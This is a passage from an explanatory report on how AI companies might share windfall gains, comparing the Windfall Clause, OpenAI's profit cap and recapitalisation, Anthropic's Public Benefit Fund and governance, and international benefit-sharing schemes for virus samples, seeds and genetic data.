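"Dislike of donating" is 0 if a company values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and 1 if it places no value on a donated dollar. Suppose the companies pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, so their dislike is 0.2. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner also does better, because the half it keeps and the half it donates are together worth 90% of the full prize to it, and a 72% chance of that is worth more than a 40% chance of the full prize.

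Bova and colleagues found that, in their main example, two companies would both gain from pledging the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Their formula gives a 23% chance of disaster without the clause and none with it. Signing became more attractive as the race became more dangerous, for instance when more companies took part. Companies that learned where they stood in the race rarely wanted to abandon the clause altogether.

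These results depend on companies caring about the causes they would fund. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, the formula leaves enmity at 0.5, and the winner loses half the prize with no gain in safety. A company far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway also gains nothing by signing. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so one refusal would cancel it.

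The model's most important assumption is that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues show that companies may want to keep the clause during the race, when it reduces a danger they all face. After the race, that danger has passed and the winner only stands to lose money by honoring the clause. They acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and that even during the race the likely winner would want weaker terms. The model therefore shows why rivals might sign together, but it does not solve the commitment problem.

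### Has anyone signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. A company could have signed one secretly, but a secret promise would earn none of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile. Valenti writes that the proposal has "mostly sat on the shelf". Pollard and Grantham-Philips surveyed the companies' plans in October and described grants, gifts of shares and a public wealth fund, but no contract of this kind. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits through the terms of their investment, not through a promise to an outside distributor.

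Like the clause, Anthropic's new fund is meant to receive a larger share as the company succeeds. Anthropic proposes to start the fund with 5% of its shares and add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with shares worth $50 billion and hold about $105 billion when the company reached $1.5 trillion. Because the additions depend on the company's value, Anthropic could not avoid them by spending heavily on research. But because the company would own the fund, no outside distributor could demand the shares.

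O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible recipients for a windfall: a fund run by experts, a body that would use AI for development projects, and a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They suggested placing such trusts in several countries with a low risk of expropriation, so that payments could switch to another trust if a government interfered with one. A trust would be a named claimant with a legal duty to collect the money on humanity's behalf.

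A nonprofit has since adopted the name. The Future of Life Institute describes the nonprofit's aim as a fund owned by all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. The fund might begin with a small part of the wealth from AI. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Anna Yelizarova, adds that the trust would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. If the $190 billion in the example went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive nearly $240 a year, about ten times as much as under an equal division among everyone.

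For now, the nonprofit does not distribute a windfall. Deric Cheng, who writes its newsletter, describes it as guiding society through the economic transition to AI, and it publishes articles on the subject. Its founders have good reason to work on the legal questions first, because a trust must exist before a company can sign a contract with it, but creating the trust would not oblige any company to sign.

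Valenti, a product manager who says he is not an economist, has looked for ways to raise money sooner. He would keep a version of the clause, with payments beginning at 0.25% of gross world product and a top rate of 25% on profits above 1%, and add a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $26 million. Electricity use is much easier to check than profit, and companies that reported no profit would still pay the fee. Valenti expects it to raise only low billions in its first decade, too little to send anyone a payment. It would also probably need a law, since data centre owners have no more reason to volunteer for a fee than developers have to sign the clause.

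## Do promises built into an AI company's ownership last?

No frontier developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but two have tried to share their gains through ownership. OpenAI gave a nonprofit a claim on its most extreme profits, then replaced that claim with shares. Anthropic has put shares into a fund it owns.

One clear advantage of shares over a profit share is that nobody has to agree on what the profit was. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, although its cash flow was positive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to the company's rapid rise in value, which forced it to revalue notes that would convert into shares. A contract based on reported profit would have paid nothing for those six months, while Anthropic's shareholders became much richer.

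### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could accept donations but not sell shares. Donations did not cover the cost of computing, so in 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

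Under OpenAI's cap, an early investor who put in $10 million could keep at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $900 million, the investor would keep it all. If it earned $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $3 billion. The cap therefore worked like a 100% rate on everything above the threshold, whereas the top rate in the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule is 50%.

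However, the nonprofit would be paid last. Each new investor also had a cap, so every funding round raised the amount OpenAI could pay investors before the nonprofit received anything. If investors put in $10 billion with an average cap of 20 times their money, the first $200 billion would go to them. The caps were also easier to change than they looked. According to press reports from 2023, OpenAI agreed to let them rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 250 times after five years and more than 600 times after ten.

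The nonprofit was supposed to protect its own claim, because its board controlled the company. But this meant that the same few people represented both the nonprofit and the company it had a claim on. The board also had less power than its formal control suggested. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The dispute was not about the cap, but a board that could not dismiss its chief executive would probably have struggled to withhold trillions of dollars from investors.

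### How investors got the cap removed

Investors could change the terms without votes because OpenAI needed their money. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on the condition that they could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The following March the Japanese investor SoftBank led a much larger round, and could cut its contribution by $10 billion or more if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025. Before the seabed terms were rewritten in 1994, the industrial states had bargained in a similar way, by withholding money that the other side could not replace.

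Altman argued that a cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were competing. A normal company would also be easier to finance. Market Memo, an investment newsletter, describes the old structure as too complex for traditional capital markets and says investors wanted clarity and shares they could sell. These are real advantages, since a pension fund can value an ordinary share much more easily than a claim that stops growing at a limit set in a private contract.

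OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have gone further and ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk, an early donor, opposed it. Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, and in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that those assets were worth much less. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still planned to remove the cap, and did so in October, before Musk's case came to trial.

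### A quarter of the company instead of the windfall

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged capped claims for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

OpenAI has not published the total it could have paid out under the caps. Suppose it was $200 billion. The table compares what the nonprofit would have received from the same payouts under each arrangement.

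| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares pay more if OpenAI is merely successful, but the cap would have paid far more if OpenAI earned an AI windfall. If OpenAI will pay out either $200 billion or $5 trillion, the shares are worth more on average only when the chance of the larger sum is below about 1.5%. A company that tells investors it may transform the economy would find it hard to put the chance that low.

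That comparison assumes the nonprofit could have collected $4.8 trillion. If its chance of collecting was below about 27%, the shares are the better deal, however likely the windfall is. That chance is a matter of judgement, but investors had the cap removed before it had brought the nonprofit any money, and they would have had far more reason to fight it with trillions at stake. Shares are also a much more ordinary form of property than a capped claim, and courts routinely protect shareholders' property.

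The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. A tenfold rise would require growth of 16.6% a year and, from a starting value of about $500 billion, would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. The warrant restores part of the old claim on extreme success, but outsiders don't know how large a part, because OpenAI described the number of extra shares only as significant.

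### The attorneys general's conditions

A state attorney general's power over charities extends to managers who part with a charity's property too cheaply. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and worked in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to agree not to oppose the deal. They set several conditions:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
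- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt the release of a model.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

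Unlike OpenAI's earlier statements of principle, these conditions have an outside enforcer. But they mainly concern control and safety, and do not fix how much the Foundation must give away each year or how much of that must go to other countries. Jennings and Bonta are elected by voters in two American states, so people in Malawi, for example, cannot vote for either of them.

The conditions may not be permanent either. A critic noted in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. A later attorney general might agree for a good reason, such as a rule having become impractical, or because a large employer had threatened to move.

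Fortune also recalls the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over the company's social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. The board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led to a boycott in July 2021, and American states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a buyer who would continue the sales. It later dismissed the brand's chief executive and spun off its ice cream businesses. The board had kept its legal powers, but Unilever could sell the businesses they covered. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it appoints the directors of the whole company.

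The Foundation's wealth gives it a financial reason not to halt a model. If its safety committee did so and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, a stake worth $130 billion would lose $13 billion. Protecting people from a dangerous system would then reduce the money available for medical research. Under the cap, the nonprofit had less to lose from a moderate fall in OpenAI's value, because it received nothing until profits were very large.

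### What the Foundation has done with its stake

OpenAI kept raising money after the recapitalisation, and in February 2026 it valued the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion. At the recapitalisation, the Foundation had promised $25 billion for health research and protection against risks from AI, without a firm deadline. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next twelve months on medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports.

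One billion dollars is a large sum for medical research, but less than 0.6% of the stake. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which here would be $9 billion. Public charities are exempt from that minimum, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. A slow start can be sensible, because a foundation with few staff would waste some of a $9 billion budget. The risk is that the Foundation becomes mainly a loyal shareholder, whose wealth grows on paper while few people receive anything.

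### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

When Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026, it made the first transfer of shares subject to its stockholders' approval. They appear to have approved it. Anthropic filed the final prospectus for its public offering on 19 November. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on that prospectus, reported that Anthropic had already transferred about 846.8 million shares. At the offer price of $83, they were worth $70.3 billion, or about $8.50 for each person in the world.

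But the shares have not left the company, because the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. A man who moves $10,000 into another of his own accounts, labelled "charity", has made the money easier to give away and perhaps more embarrassing to spend on himself, but he is no poorer. Anthropic's other shareholders will bear the cost when the fund gives the shares to someone else or sells them and gives away the cash. According to Mowshowitz, the company does not expect to pay dividends, so the fund will have little income until then.

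Anthropic could add more shares as its share price rises. The first step is $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price, and each later step is 50% above the one before. A step counts only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and also averages above it over the last 10 days before the transfer. At each step the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares, or none.

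The next table shows how much difference that choice makes, assuming the fund gives nothing away and the total number of shares stays the same.

| Share price | Value of the whole company | Fund if the board never adds shares | Fund if the board always adds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.1 trillion | $105 billion | $148 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.2 trillion | $158 billion | $285 billion |
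| $280 | $4.7 trillion | $237 billion | $522 billion |
| $630 | $10.7 trillion | $534 billion | $1.6 trillion |

If the board approved every addition, the fund's share of the company would rise from 5% to 15% by the last row of the table. This rising share is the feature that most resembles the Windfall Clause, but two-thirds of the money in that row is at the board's discretion. Directors would have to approve the largest transfers just when the shares had become most valuable.

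In practice, the total number of shares will change. Anthropic calculated the original 5% from the number of shares in June 2026, including those it expected to issue for options and notes. It then sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares in November, which would have reduced the fund's stake to about 4.6%. The sale also diluted other owners, and the company received cash in return. But a fund meant to hold a fixed percentage would need a rule for topping up its stake, and Anthropic's additions depend on the share price instead.

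### Who decides, and who could complain?

Anthropic's board decides on the fund's payments until it has approved rules for them, and the fund's managers will then take over. The first four managers are chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works to improve health care in poorer countries. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company planned to publish details of the fund's governance within a few months of the October announcement.

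The fund may give shares or money to charities, pay people directly or sell its shares to finance other public projects. Anthropic has firmly ruled out only lobbying and political donations. Workers who lose income because of AI could be among the recipients, but Anthropic has not promised any group a particular sum.

Nobody outside the company has an obvious claim. A displaced worker could not sue for a payment that Anthropic never promised. The fund is not a charity, so an attorney general would not have the usual power to protect charitable property. An investor might sue if Anthropic had described the fund falsely in its prospectus, but investors would normally lose money if the fund gave away too much, so they would have little reason to sue because it gave too little.

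There is one possible exception. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law gives outsiders no claim of their own, but stockholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce that duty. At the closing price on 20 November, about 22,500 shares would have been enough, so a well-funded charity could buy enough shares to sue. It would probably still lose, because the same law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person might have made. A board that had discussed the fund and decided to wait would be hard to fault.

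### Votes after the share sale

Whether the fund pays depends on the board, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic has five classes of shares and has deliberately separated financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Entitled to profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
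| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders can therefore choose three directors no matter how many shares the public buys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they would keep this power even if they gave away 98% of their shares, which removes one selfish reason not to give. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their special share follows the public's vote. The special share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

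According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four directors, though one of those choices needs additional approval. Anthropic created the trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would have a say in how it balances profit and public benefit. One of the trust's five seats was vacant in November. Shah chairs the trust, and the other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

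If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the founders' three and order the fund to make large payments, but they might not want to. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Nobody on the trust represents the fund's possible recipients. Shah also chairs the trust, which elects most of the board, and is a manager of the fund that the board oversees. This dual role may help people outside the United States, because Shah knows the health needs of poor countries well, but it leaves the fund with one fewer independent critic.

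The trust's designers explained in 2023, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the majority needed would grow over time as AI became more powerful. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz concluded that after the share sale, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

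This structure does protect the fund from some of the investors who would pay for it. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, before extra shares slightly diluted them, and neither can vote to stop a transfer. But OpenAI's investors got its cap removed by attaching conditions to their money, and Anthropic will also need a lot of money. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 2026, which is almost exactly what the fund's shares were worth at the offer price. Suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and deliveries, though Zinner found no sign that they had used them to pressure the company. Anthropic kept $117 billion from the sale, so it can refuse unwelcome conditions for a while.

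### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic says about 20% of the company is committed to public benefit, a figure that includes two other pledges as well as the fund. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80% of their shares. Each held about 240 million ordinary shares before the sale, so the promised shares are worth about $112 billion in total at the offer price, considerably more than the fund.

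In its prospectus, Anthropic described these promises as voluntary, revocable statements of intent with no legal force. It had a duty to tell investors this, and it also warned them that charities might sell enough donated shares to lower the price. A founder can delay a gift for tax reasons, give to a favourite university or change their mind. Public opinion is the main safeguard against broken promises, and it may work better on seven well-known people than on a company whose managers change.

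The employees' scheme is less famous, but Anthropic already recorded $2.1 billion of costs for it in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses. When an employee pledges shares to charity, the company issues matching shares, and about half the staff take part. Once a charity owns the shares, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back. But the employees choose the charities, so many of the gifts may go to local causes.

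### Why keep so much discretion?

Anthropic chose an LLC instead of a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. An American charity generally has to show that the people it helps are in need or belong to another group the law treats as charitable. It might have trouble sending monthly payments to thousands of accountants who had lost well-paid jobs but still had savings, while an LLC could pay them immediately. The company also argues that AI is advancing quickly and may need bolder responses than the $200 million it has already committed to studying and addressing economic disruption.

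It compared the rising stake to executive pay. Technology companies often give their leaders more shares when the company reaches a higher value, and Anthropic proposes to give those shares to the public instead. The comparison is attractive, but it also shows that the proposal lacks a way to enforce the promise. An executive whose contract promised more shares at a certain price could sue if the board refused to hand them over.

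Critics have mainly questioned how open the fund will be. LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to judge, EconoTimes reported. In October Anthropic had not said who would run the fund or what share price would trigger additions to it. The prospectus included both details, but the rules for choosing recipients were still to come.

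Anthropic could have given up more control and still kept its flexibility. For example, it could have promised to transfer a tenth of the shares each year to people or organisations outside the company, while choosing the recipients annually. It could also have made the 2% additions automatic unless the company was in financial trouble. Neither change would have stopped it from helping displaced workers quickly. Uncertainty about the best use of the money is a good reason to leave the recipients undecided, but a much weaker reason to leave undecided whether to pay.

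### The two companies and the five tests

The next table applies the tests of a binding promise to OpenAI's old and new arrangements and to Anthropic's fund.

| Test | OpenAI's cap, 2019 | OpenAI Foundation's shares, 2025 | Anthropic's fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes? | The company, to the nonprofit that controlled it | Nobody; the Foundation already owns the shares | Anthropic, but only to its own subsidiary |
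| What triggers payment? | Returns above investors' caps | None for the shares; a tenfold price rise for the warrant | None for the first 5%; price steps of 50% for additions |
| How much? | Everything above the caps | About 26% at first, plus an unspecified number of shares | 5%, plus up to 2% at each step |
| Who can enforce it? | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general | The same | No outsider directly |
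| Who can change it? | The board and investors, unless an attorney general objects | The Foundation for its spending; OpenAI and the attorneys general for the conditions | Anthropic's board |

OpenAI promised the most with its cap, which lasted six years. The Foundation's shares would provide less if profits were extremely large, but they are the only large holding in the table that belongs to a separate charity overseen by a public official. Anthropic has described the fund to thousands of investors, so it cannot pretend the fund does not exist, but it can still leave the shares there unused for decades.

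If Elon Musk carried out his promise of a SpaceX share for every American child, it would rank above OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises on the last two tests, because each child would own a share outright and neither Musk nor SpaceX could take it back. Until then it ranks below both, because Musk has announced only an intention, while OpenAI has handed over its shares and Anthropic has at least set its own aside.

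### All of humanity, or one country?

Musk's promise is the narrowest of the three. It would give nothing to children outside the United States, who make up roughly 97% of the world's children.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and a cure for a disease could help people everywhere if poor countries could afford it. But much of the nonprofit's early giving stayed in the United States. Its People-First AI Fund, launched in 2025 with $50 million, was open only to American nonprofits. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would pay "citizens". OpenAI did not specify how the fund would be financed, but if the American government ran it, those citizens would presumably be American.

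Anthropic has not limited its fund to one country, and Shah's experience makes gifts to poorer countries more likely than if four technology executives were in charge. But the company chose labour-market disruption as its example, and the workers it notices first will probably be those American journalists and politicians talk about. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose a job to the same model and have no government able to pressure Anthropic.

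The companies' promises allowed them to choose any of these recipients, and a company may reasonably start with people it can reach. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund divided everything they held equally among everyone alive, each person would receive a single payment of about $30. A government or company that wanted to change lives with the total would have to give it to far fewer people. But the Convention at least obliges the Authority to consider mankind as a whole and to pay particular attention to developing states, whereas neither American company has accepted a duty to give even a tenth of its money to people outside the United States.

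## Have other agreements made companies or states pay the world?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to send a fixed share of its wealth abroad, and seabed miners have not yet paid any royalties. Governments have also tried to collect money for the world from drug makers, seed companies, oil-producing states and the largest multinationals. The table compares five of these attempts and a planned extension of the first.

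| Arrangement | Promise | Trigger | Paid to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework, 2011 | $28 million a year from industry, plus vaccines in a pandemic | Use of a global laboratory network | $350 million |
| Pandemic agreement, 2025 | A similar exchange for other diseases | Still under negotiation | Nothing |
| Plant treaty, 2001 | 0.77% of a product's sales | Sale of a restricted product bred from shared seeds | $824,680 by May 2025 |
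| Cali Fund, 2025 | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | None; payment is voluntary | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Article 82 of the Convention, 1982 | 1% to 7% of output from the outer continental shelf | The sixth year of production at a site | Nothing |
| Pillar One, 2021 | Taxing rights over a quarter of very high profits | Revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10% | Nothing |

### Virus samples in return for money and vaccines

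Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new viruses every year. They rely on a network of about 150 laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The laboratories test samples from patients, and WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next season's vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu samples to the network. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and feared that Indonesians wouldn't be able to afford it.

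After four years of talks, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011. A company that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential must sign a contract with WHO. In that contract, a vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating part of its output during a pandemic, reserving part for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. These contracts have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

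No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive. A government with a vaccine factory on its territory might block their export. According to WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), an independent group urged WHO in 2016 to ask such governments to promise in advance not to do so.

Companies have paid the other part, a yearly cash contribution, since 2012. Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and use the network owe a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Negotiators set that total at half the network's estimated running costs in 2010. Each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average sales of influenza products, and each band has a weight. If a company's weight is 10 and all the companies' weights add up to 200,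 it owes a twentieth of the total, or $1.4 million.

#### Totals and arrears

By June 2023, companies had paid 97% to 99% of the total invoiced for each year from 2013 to 2021, but only 68% for 2022, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). About $15 million was still outstanding, including $9 million for 2022. The most recent year always looks worst because only about half the money arrives in the year it is invoiced.

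WHO now puts the total collected at $350 million. If it asked for $28 million every year from 2013 to 2025, on top of the $18 million that companies gave voluntarily in 2012, companies still owed about $32 million. That is a little more than one year's contribution, which suggests late payment more than refusal.

#### Why do companies pay?

Companies' supply contracts are legally binding, but the 2016 reviewers found that their cash contributions are not. To collect them, the reviewers found, WHO could rely only on "skilful negotiation" and a company's fear of embarrassment. Member states can also press their own companies to pay.

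WHO also has a stronger threat, which is to stop supplying viruses to a company that refuses to sign a contract. It treats this as a last resort because a cut-off might leave the world with less vaccine. With reluctant companies, it starts with informal reminders, then goes to their governments and senior managers. By 2016 this gradual approach had helped in negotiations with two manufacturers. A company that pays late does not face a cut-off, but it would be starting a dispute with the network whose viruses it will need next year.

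The payments are also small for the industry, which sells several billion dollars' worth of influenza vaccine a year. WHO identified 39 contributors in 2015, so the average bill was about $700,000. The companies helped to design the formula, and the reviewers thought this explained much of their willingness to pay. Because the total is fixed, a company that avoids paying its share increases its competitors' bills. Some industry representatives complained to the reviewers that not every company that should contribute did.

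WHO has to work to find out who should pay. In 2015 it sent its questionnaire to 256 companies and institutions, and only 90 replied. The fixed total of $28 million has also lost much of its value. A rough survey in 2016 put the network's running costs at $122 million, which would have made the industry's half $61 million. WHO's advisers discussed changing the total in 2023, but WHO still gives the same figure.

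### A wider system still under negotiation

The influenza contracts depend on companies wanting a physical sample. In January 2020 Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online, without waiting for a sample of the virus. An agreement that charges for samples could collect nothing from such a company.

Negotiators tried to address this in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025. It provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system covering both samples and sequence data. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO access to about 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. They would also make yearly payments. Members left the details to an annex, which they planned to finish within a year.

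They missed that deadline. On 1 May 2026 the members agreed they needed more time (WHO, 2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whether to leave influenza out (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November they reaffirmed their new target, the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

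No country can sign the main agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement will then come into force 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, according to Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026). The 1982 Convention reached a similar threshold with almost no ratifications from states whose companies might mine. The same could happen here, especially as President Trump issued an order in January 2025 for the United States to leave WHO a year later. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but its government would have no duty to encourage it to do so.

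### Seeds, and how to avoid paying for them

A breeder who wants wheat that resists a new fungus may need an old variety from Ethiopia or Iran. In 2001, members of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture. Under the treaty, countries put seeds of dozens of crops into a shared pool called the Multilateral System. Anyone who takes seeds from the pool for research or breeding signs a standard contract.

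The contract requires payment only if the user sells a product that contains the shared material and stops others from using that product for research and breeding, as a patent can. The rate is 1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction, or 0.77% of total sales. A company that sells $10 million of a patented wheat each year would owe $77,000 a year. If it left other breeders free to use the wheat, it would owe nothing, though the contract encourages a voluntary payment.

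A company can also choose to pay 0.5% on all its sales of the crop, whether or not the products contain shared material. That would be much easier to check. But a company with $100 million of wheat sales would then owe $500,000 a year instead of $77,000, so it has little reason to choose this option.

Users paid $824,680 from the start of the scheme until May 2025, according to FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid 89% of that. The smallest of the six payers contributed $218. User payments made up 2.2% of the fund's $36.9 million, while governments gave 90%, led by Norway and Italy. The fund has financed projects in developing countries, but mostly with ordinary aid money.

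Users had several ways to avoid the trigger, nearly all of them legal. The simplest was to protect a new variety with plant breeders' rights, as is usual in Europe, instead of a patent. These rights stop competitors from selling the variety but let them breed from it, so they do not trigger a payment. Slow development also helped users avoid payment, because a new variety can take ten years or more to develop and a company owes nothing until it sells one. By then its breeders may have crossed the original seed with dozens of others, and an outsider would struggle to show that the new variety contained any of it.

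Users could also get the same seeds without signing the contract. ICRISAT, an international crop institute in India, distributes its large sorghum collection on the treaty's terms, but the US Department of Agriculture held many of the same seeds in its own gene bank and supplied them without the contract. According to ProSpecieRara, a Swiss foundation that preserves old crop varieties, the department's customers ordered four times more of ICRISAT's seeds from the department than from ICRISAT over one six-year period. These customers were mainly companies and commercially minded academics. The difference in terms gave them a financial reason to order from the department, though American breeders may also have found a domestic supplier more convenient.

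The treaty's members have spent more than a decade discussing a subscription, under which a company would pay a small percentage of its seed sales each year for access to the pool. Nobody would then have to trace a gene through ten years of crosses. But a subscription would not help much if companies could still find the seeds elsewhere.

### Genetic data that anyone can download

Biologists store the genetic codes of plants, animals and microbes in public databases, and companies use these codes to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. In 2024, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) agreed at a summit in Cali, Colombia, to create a fund through which these companies would share their gains. The fund opened in February 2025. Half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

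The suggested contribution is 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. A drug company with $50 billion of revenue and $12 billion of profit would pay $120 million under the profit option or $50 million under the revenue option. The revenue option is cheaper for any company with a profit margin above 10%, which most large drug companies have. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year.

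By the end of 2025, the Cali Fund had received $1,000, from a British firm called TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that two more firms had contributed by October 2026, bringing the total received to $7,085, and that another $3,571 had been pledged.

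Companies have no duty to pay and lose nothing if they don't, because the databases are free to use. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. National laws could change this, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had passed, or was even discussing, a law to encourage payment. The United States has never joined the CBD.

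Companies also object to the fund's design. They worry about how it will spend the money, and about paying once to the fund and again under national laws. The drug industry's international federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken ideas about how researchers use genetic data. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, describe documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the rationale for the fund. A single sequence may well contribute little to a medicine that took ten years of research, but that is a better argument for a lower rate than for paying nothing.

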